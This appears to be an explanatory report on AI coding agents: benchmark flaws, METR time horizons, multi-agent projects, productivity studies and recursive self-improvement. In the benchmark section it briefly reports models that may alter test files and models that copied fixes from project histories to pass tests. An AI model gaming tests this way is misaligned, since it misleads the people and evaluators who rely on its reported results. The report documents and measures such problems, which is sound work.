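Choosing the next command requires reasoning, so reasoning training should help agents plan, use tools correctly and recover from errors. The evidence is clearest for recovery. GPT-4 Turbo often got stuck after a failed edit, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not make later ones more likely in models trained to reason.

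But reasoning models account for only part of this progress. Anthropic noticed that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating one mistake. Unlike o1, it did not write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, beat DeepSeek-V3 by only seven points on SWE-bench Verified.

Verdent's test produced a similarly small figure. Turning on Claude Sonnet 4.5's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before acting, added two points in each of the two scaffolds. This probably understates how much reasoning training contributes, because the model keeps what it learned in training even when the mode is off.

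### Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent

Before 2025, people often copied code from a chatbot into their editor. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This agent could work directly on files on a developer's computer and run commands there.

OpenAI released its own coding agent in May 2025 and reused the name Codex. The new Codex could work on a task in an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers and run tests until they passed. It used a version of the reasoning model o3 that OpenAI had trained further on software tasks by reinforcement learning, so the agent built on the earlier advance in reasoning models.

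### Leaked solutions and faulty tests

As scores rose, the flaws in SWE-bench mattered more. Xia and colleagues read all 300 tasks in the Lite set and found that 4.3% had the complete fix in the issue description. Another 10.0% lacked information needed to solve them, and 5.0% included a misleading solution.

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to remove such tasks. OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, then selected 500 for the benchmark. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks from the benchmark that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. Some tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as a new function with the exact name "get_annotation". Others checked for fixes to bugs that were not in the description.

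The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, so the best models were probably close to the limit. But models could solve some of the flawed tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought included a detail from the release notes of a later version of Django.

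The tasks come from public projects, so models may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that all three could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Given only the ID number of the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

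An agent can also look up the answer during the test. Cognition guarded against this in 2024 by deleting later changes from each project's history and reading Devin's successful runs. It also restored the test files after each run in case Devin had altered them. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

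### Harder benchmarks and current scores

SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An 80% score is suspicious if only about 70% of the tasks are sound. Some broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, but reviewers named this as the main problem in under 10% of the benchmark's tasks. Models must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks too, perhaps by guessing the missing details or recalling the original fix.

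Companies' own scores are also hard to compare. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) notes that companies often say little about the scaffold, tools and number of attempts behind a score. Marie therefore doubts the ranking in results published in September 2026, which seemed to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 in agentic coding, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind.

Some newer benchmarks try to avoid leaks by using work that has never been public, and others cover more than coding. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November 2026, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

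Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test built from companies' private code, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, came first with 38.8%, or about 31 successes in 80 attempts. It attempted each of the ten tasks eight times, and with so few tasks, a different selection could have changed the score considerably. The score is less than half the best on SWE-bench Pro. The models could not have memorised these solutions, but the tasks may also be harder, and the results do not show which contributes more to the gap.

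## Late 2025 to 2026: agents that work for hours or days

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a given probability. Unlike a percentage score, it has no maximum. The best agents' time horizon rose from a few minutes in early 2024 to about a working week in late 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR (2026) released version 1.1 the following January, with 228 tasks, up from 170. The shortest take people a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an eight-hour task in which the goal is to speed up a tool for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips.

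METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

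*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

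The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. The formula explains how both can be true. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so *t* must be short enough for (*h*/*t*)^β to equal 4:

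80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If *β* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, or three hours. A *β* of about 0.6 fits METR's figures for Opus 4.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or 71 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 71 minutes | 80% | 91% |
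| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

The slope is shallow partly because the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

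Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve further. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the altered results were strictly better.

### From minutes to half a day

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for models that were among the best when they came out. The first six come from version 1.1. METR measured the last two after correcting an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.

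| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, late-2023 version | November 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
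| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. In version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months. The faster rate raises yearly growth in horizons from about 3.6-fold to about sevenfold.

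Part of this change comes from the tasks. On the original set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, steepening the trend between them. The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI in the range where much of the early growth took place. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models crossed the easier range between 2024 and early 2025, so their progress then probably looks faster than it was. Epoch AI has formally tested these data for acceleration.

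*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning. According to the post, companies had used little compute for it and could increase that amount quickly, but only until it became a sizeable share of their total. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

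### Running out of hard tasks

To place a model on this scale, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of them. Opus 4.6 solved many of the longest tasks, so METR had few left that could set an upper limit on its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the corrected figure fell from 12 hours to just over seven. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

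Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one person's attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to try it. Estimating how long a task would take is cheaper but rough. METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Errors of this kind affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task took half as long as METR thought, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that grew with task length could still distort the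 trend, for example if METR had given its harder tasks to better programmers.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks, mostly with estimated times. According to Faisal, again citing The Information, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is near the top of what Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had thought likely in January. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

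### What made longer work possible

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth up to early 2025 mainly to greater reliability and adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning on long tasks probably contributed to all of these, since a model rewarded only for finishing the whole task can learn to trace a failed test at step 40 to a faulty assumption at step 12. As in mathematics, the model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn, so stronger base models can be trained on longer tasks.

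Scaffolds helped with memory by splitting a long project into sessions. Each session starts with a fresh context window and the notes from earlier sessions.

Delegation also saves space in the lead agent's context window. The lead agent can give a narrow job, such as finding every place where a program handles dates, to a second agent with its own context window. If ten such agents each read 150,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token summary, the lead agent reads 10,000 tokens instead of 1.5 million. However, two agents may make conflicting changes.

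A team of agents can do a lot of work even if none of them has a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Teams therefore gain most when a project divides into parts that agents can finish and check separately.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates a program from a language people write, such as C, into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in about two weeks without internet access. The compiler was about 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust, and it could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

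The team had no lead agent. Each copy worked in its own isolated environment, in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended:

1. The agent read the project's notes and chose a problem, such as a type of C statement that the compiler could not yet handle.
2. It claimed the problem by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed it, the agent had to choose again.
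3. It wrote the code and ran the tests.
4. It merged the other agents' latest changes into its copy, resolved any conflicts, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.

This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It stopped working on Linux. Compiling Linux is one huge job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. The test software compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the problem was in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down. This let different agents work on bugs in different files.

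The project used nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote about 140 million tokens. Assuming ten tokens per line, the finished compiler makes up less than 1% of them. The rest were reasoning, commands and code that the agents later replaced.

The compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites Carlini tried. But the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations turned off, and it relied on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini had also tried earlier models, including Opus 4.5, which could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile any large real project.

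C compilers are unusually well suited to this approach. Programmers have written them for half a century, so the model had probably seen many in training, and good tests already existed. Carlini also spent much of his effort on the tests and the reference check, which the agents used to find what to fix next.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Seven months later a much larger team solved a problem whose answer nobody had published. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

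∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force. The second term describes how the flow carries itself along, which can make changes in velocity steeper, while viscosity smooths them out. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Blowup does occur in a simpler equation, where a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. That quantity equals 1/(1 − *t*), so it becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity counteracts this kind of growth, but for decades nobody could prove whether it always prevents blowup.

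The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the official rules accept a proof of blowup under a smooth outside force. OpenAI published such a proof on 8 September 2026. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. Software has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without an outside force.

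The run amounts to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. Much of that effort may have gone into parallel attempts that led nowhere, so the total doesn't mean that any agent had a horizon of 100 years. A proof suits a large team because mathematicians can divide it into lemmas, smaller results that the main proof relies on, and proof-checking software can check each lemma separately.

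### Why checkable work went first

In 2026 hobbyists used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. A studio normally sells only the machine code, which lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to variables and functions. An agent can take one function from the game, write source code that might have produced it, and run that code through the compiler the studio used. Software then compares the result with the original and shows the agent which instructions differ. The function is finished when the two match exactly. A game contains thousands of functions, so many agents can work at once on different functions.

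TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* says the work suits AI agents because of this automatic comparison. Checks of this kind provide rewards during training and feedback while an agent works, so agents improve fastest on tasks that have them. But the comparison covers only part of what a programmer wants. Rebuilt code can match perfectly and still call the player's health "var_14", and comparing it with the machine code won't reveal a better name. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

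METR's tasks share this bias towards work that software can check. Most are software tasks, and they come with everything needed to solve them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

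The human times also come from people new to each project. When METR asked outside contractors to repeat jobs that its own staff had done, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take an insider 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the project.

Automatic grading also overstates the agents' abilities. METR found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Its November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still improved on this task, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier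 to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5, in METR's rating.

The gap may be larger in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of agents. Faisal gives these as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is uncertain because the METR figures are extrapolations and because staff may give agents tasks that nobody could complete. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

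## 2025 to 2026: do coding agents make software work faster?

An agent with a long time horizon does not necessarily save its users much time, because they still have to explain the task, check the result and fix mistakes. Sometimes this takes longer than doing the work themselves. Researchers have tried to measure the net effect by timing programmers with and without AI and by tracking how much software they produce.

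### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, in open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code could not distort the result.

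Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The conditions made it hard for AI to help. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. An agent that finds the right file in seconds saves little time for someone who already knows where it is. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may not apply to other settings or later models. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured matters beyond this study, because much of the other evidence on AI's benefits comes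 from asking people.

### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. For the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so both results are compatible with no effect.

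METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

If programmers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the programmer holds back the long task, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

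METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers worked on something else while their agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably helping more in early 2026 than a year before, but says the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR phrased the question.

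Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. If an agent builds a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the task is done ten times as fast. But if the programmer would never have spent ten hours on it, the gain is only what the dashboard is worth.

Even the answers about value are probably too high. People have to guess how their month would have gone without AI, and the programmers in the first trial misjudged this by about 40 percentage points. The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when programmers in that trial were working more slowly with AI, although the two groups did different work. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the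 lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

Records of agent use don't rely on people's memories, but they still don't measure how much the work was worth. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each piece of successful work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person, and METR treats these as a rough upper limit on productivity gains. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of three and a half would not have existed without AI.

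### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active programmer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise.

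To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, with programmers whose AI use had not changed in the same months as a baseline. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling came at the same time for all programmers, in early 2026. It could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI, so AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier level.

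The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that programmers weren't meeting the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This fits with METR's first trial, which took place in large, mature projects.

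The company was also unusually well placed to benefit. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and its monthly Claude Code bill per programmer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. He and colleagues therefore consider their estimates closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

### From lines of code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub programmers. It matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared how their output changed over the following 30 weeks.

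The table shows the effects in the last ten of those weeks. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users. Supervised agents work alongside the programmer, while autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
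| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The combined figures add together effects from different groups of programmers, so no single group achieved them. Some of the increase may also reflect people adopting a new tool just as they begin a busy period. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at programmers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, which is too small to explain the effect of agents on commits. The estimates for releases are much less certain, and for two of the three supervised tools they were close to zero.

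App stores show a similar gap between production and use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier months' apps had. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them.

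### What people delegate

How much time AI saves overall depends on which parts of the job people give it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used Codex usage data to examine which parts those are. The researchers are OpenAI employees and paid contractors studying the company's own product, and they measured how people used Codex but not how much those people gained from it.

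Most requests concerned software, but many went beyond writing new code to explaining existing code, testing changes, setting up applications and managing projects. Requests also grew larger. The share of sampled individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A language model estimated those times from the requests, so the figures include tasks that Codex may have failed to complete.

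### Amdahl's law

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the overall gain. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a programmer spends five hours of a ten-hour job writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes five hours, so the job takes 5.5 hours and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast.

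| Share of the job sped up | That part 2 times as fast | That part 10 times as fast | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

The top row shows how a tenfold gain in coding could raise finished output by only about 30%, close to the rise in releases. The formula can produce a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial only if AI also adds work, such as writing prompts and correcting bad code. If the programmer in the example spent six extra hours on these tasks, the ten-hour job would take 11.5 hours.

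Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but people can use the time they save to do more of the work that got faster. METR's transcript analysis gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours at four times the usual speed, then spends four hours in meetings. The day's output equals 20 hours of unaided work, or 2.5 times as much as usual. Amdahl's law gives 1.6 for the same split. The higher figure is right only if the extra code is as valuable as the rest, even though there were no extra meetings to decide what to build.

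Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. In their model of the production stages, fitted to the autocomplete data, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by far more than that, probably because they also do some of the work at later stages. The limit therefore rises as AI takes over more of the job.

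### Review, coordination and low-value code

Code review quickly became a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

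The steady rate of reversals therefore makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it is only limited reassurance, because programmers usually reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. The rate would not reflect code that works today but is hard to modify next year.

Running several agents at once also takes attention, since someone has to divide the work, answer questions and combine the results. About two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two tasks at once during a week in June 2026. Among the seven METR staff, the one with the largest estimated time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average. However, some of the extra tasks may have been hardly worth doing.

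Such low-value work makes any count of output hard to interpret. In another analysis, METR (2026) considered a case in which AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 80% and those tasks account for about 11% of the value of all work. Total output then rises by only around 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people tend to use AI for the jobs on which it saves the most time.

### How far the results apply to AI research

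AI researchers write a lot of code, so some of these gains should carry over to their work. Engineers at AI companies may gain more than most programmers, because they have early access to the best models and much of their code is new. At OpenAI, nearly 29% of Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week Johnston and colleagues examined.

Epoch AI estimated the output of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code. It used language models to estimate how long each merged change would have taken an engineer without AI. The share of working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% is based on only two days out of 101, but the rate was still about 1% in late 2025, when Epoch had far more data. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since without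 AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

None of these studies measured researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the useful output of one AI researcher. Besides writing code, a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean. If an agent writes the code for a training run in one hour instead of ten, and the run then takes four days, the whole experiment takes 97 hours instead of 106. The researcher gets through experiments only about 9% faster, unless they have enough computing power to run others in the meantime.

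Human review is also becoming less common in software for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. For pull requests from "fleet operators", contributors with strong signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

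## 1965 to 2026: the idea of self-improving AI and the first working loops

An agent that can edit an AI project's code can also edit the code it runs on, or the code that trains its successor. Decades before any program could do this, researchers asked where it might lead.

### Good's argument and the size of each step

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the idea of self-improving AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design even better ones, and he wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He concluded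 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument leaves out the size of each improvement. If each were half as large as the one before, all of them together would add up to only twice the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, took up this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gains by using its latest improvement to improve itself. He illustrated it with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads, on average, to *k* neutrons in the next round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows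 exponentially if *k* is above 1.

Suppose an AI's first improvement is worth 10 points and each improvement leads to another *k* times as large. After ten improvements, the total is about 20 points if *k* is 0.5, 100 if it is 1, and 1,133 if it is 1.5.

Yudkowsky gave an argument for each case. Returns may shrink quickly, because many computing problems need exponentially more effort for each further gain. If an AI's gain is the natural logarithm of its effort, 1,000 units of effort produce a gain of 6.908 units, and adding those units to its effort raises the next gain only to 6.915. Returns may instead stay close to 1, as they have in the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Or they may be far higher, since evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance from early hominids to modern humans, and people have never been able to rewrite their own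 brains, as a self-improving AI could. Yudkowsky defended this last view but treated the question as open.

The pace also depends on how long each round takes. In the Chicago reactor, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a few neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. In AI, an agent can rewrite its own software in hours, but training a large model takes months and building a chip factory takes years.

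### Three separate claims

People use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI assists AI research. A useful result, such as faster training code, is enough to show this.
2. Better AI makes that assistance stronger. Testing this means giving an older and a newer system the same improvement to make, with the same resources, and comparing them.
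3. The process runs without people. To judge this, we need to know what people chose, built and checked.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. An AI could make training 1% cheaper every year without getting any better at finding savings. An AI could also become a much better assistant while people still chose every experiment. A loop could run unattended for a week without changing the program that drives it.

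In mid-2026 OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Many observers replied that agents carrying out engineers' requests (the first claim) are a long way from agents running the whole effort (the third).

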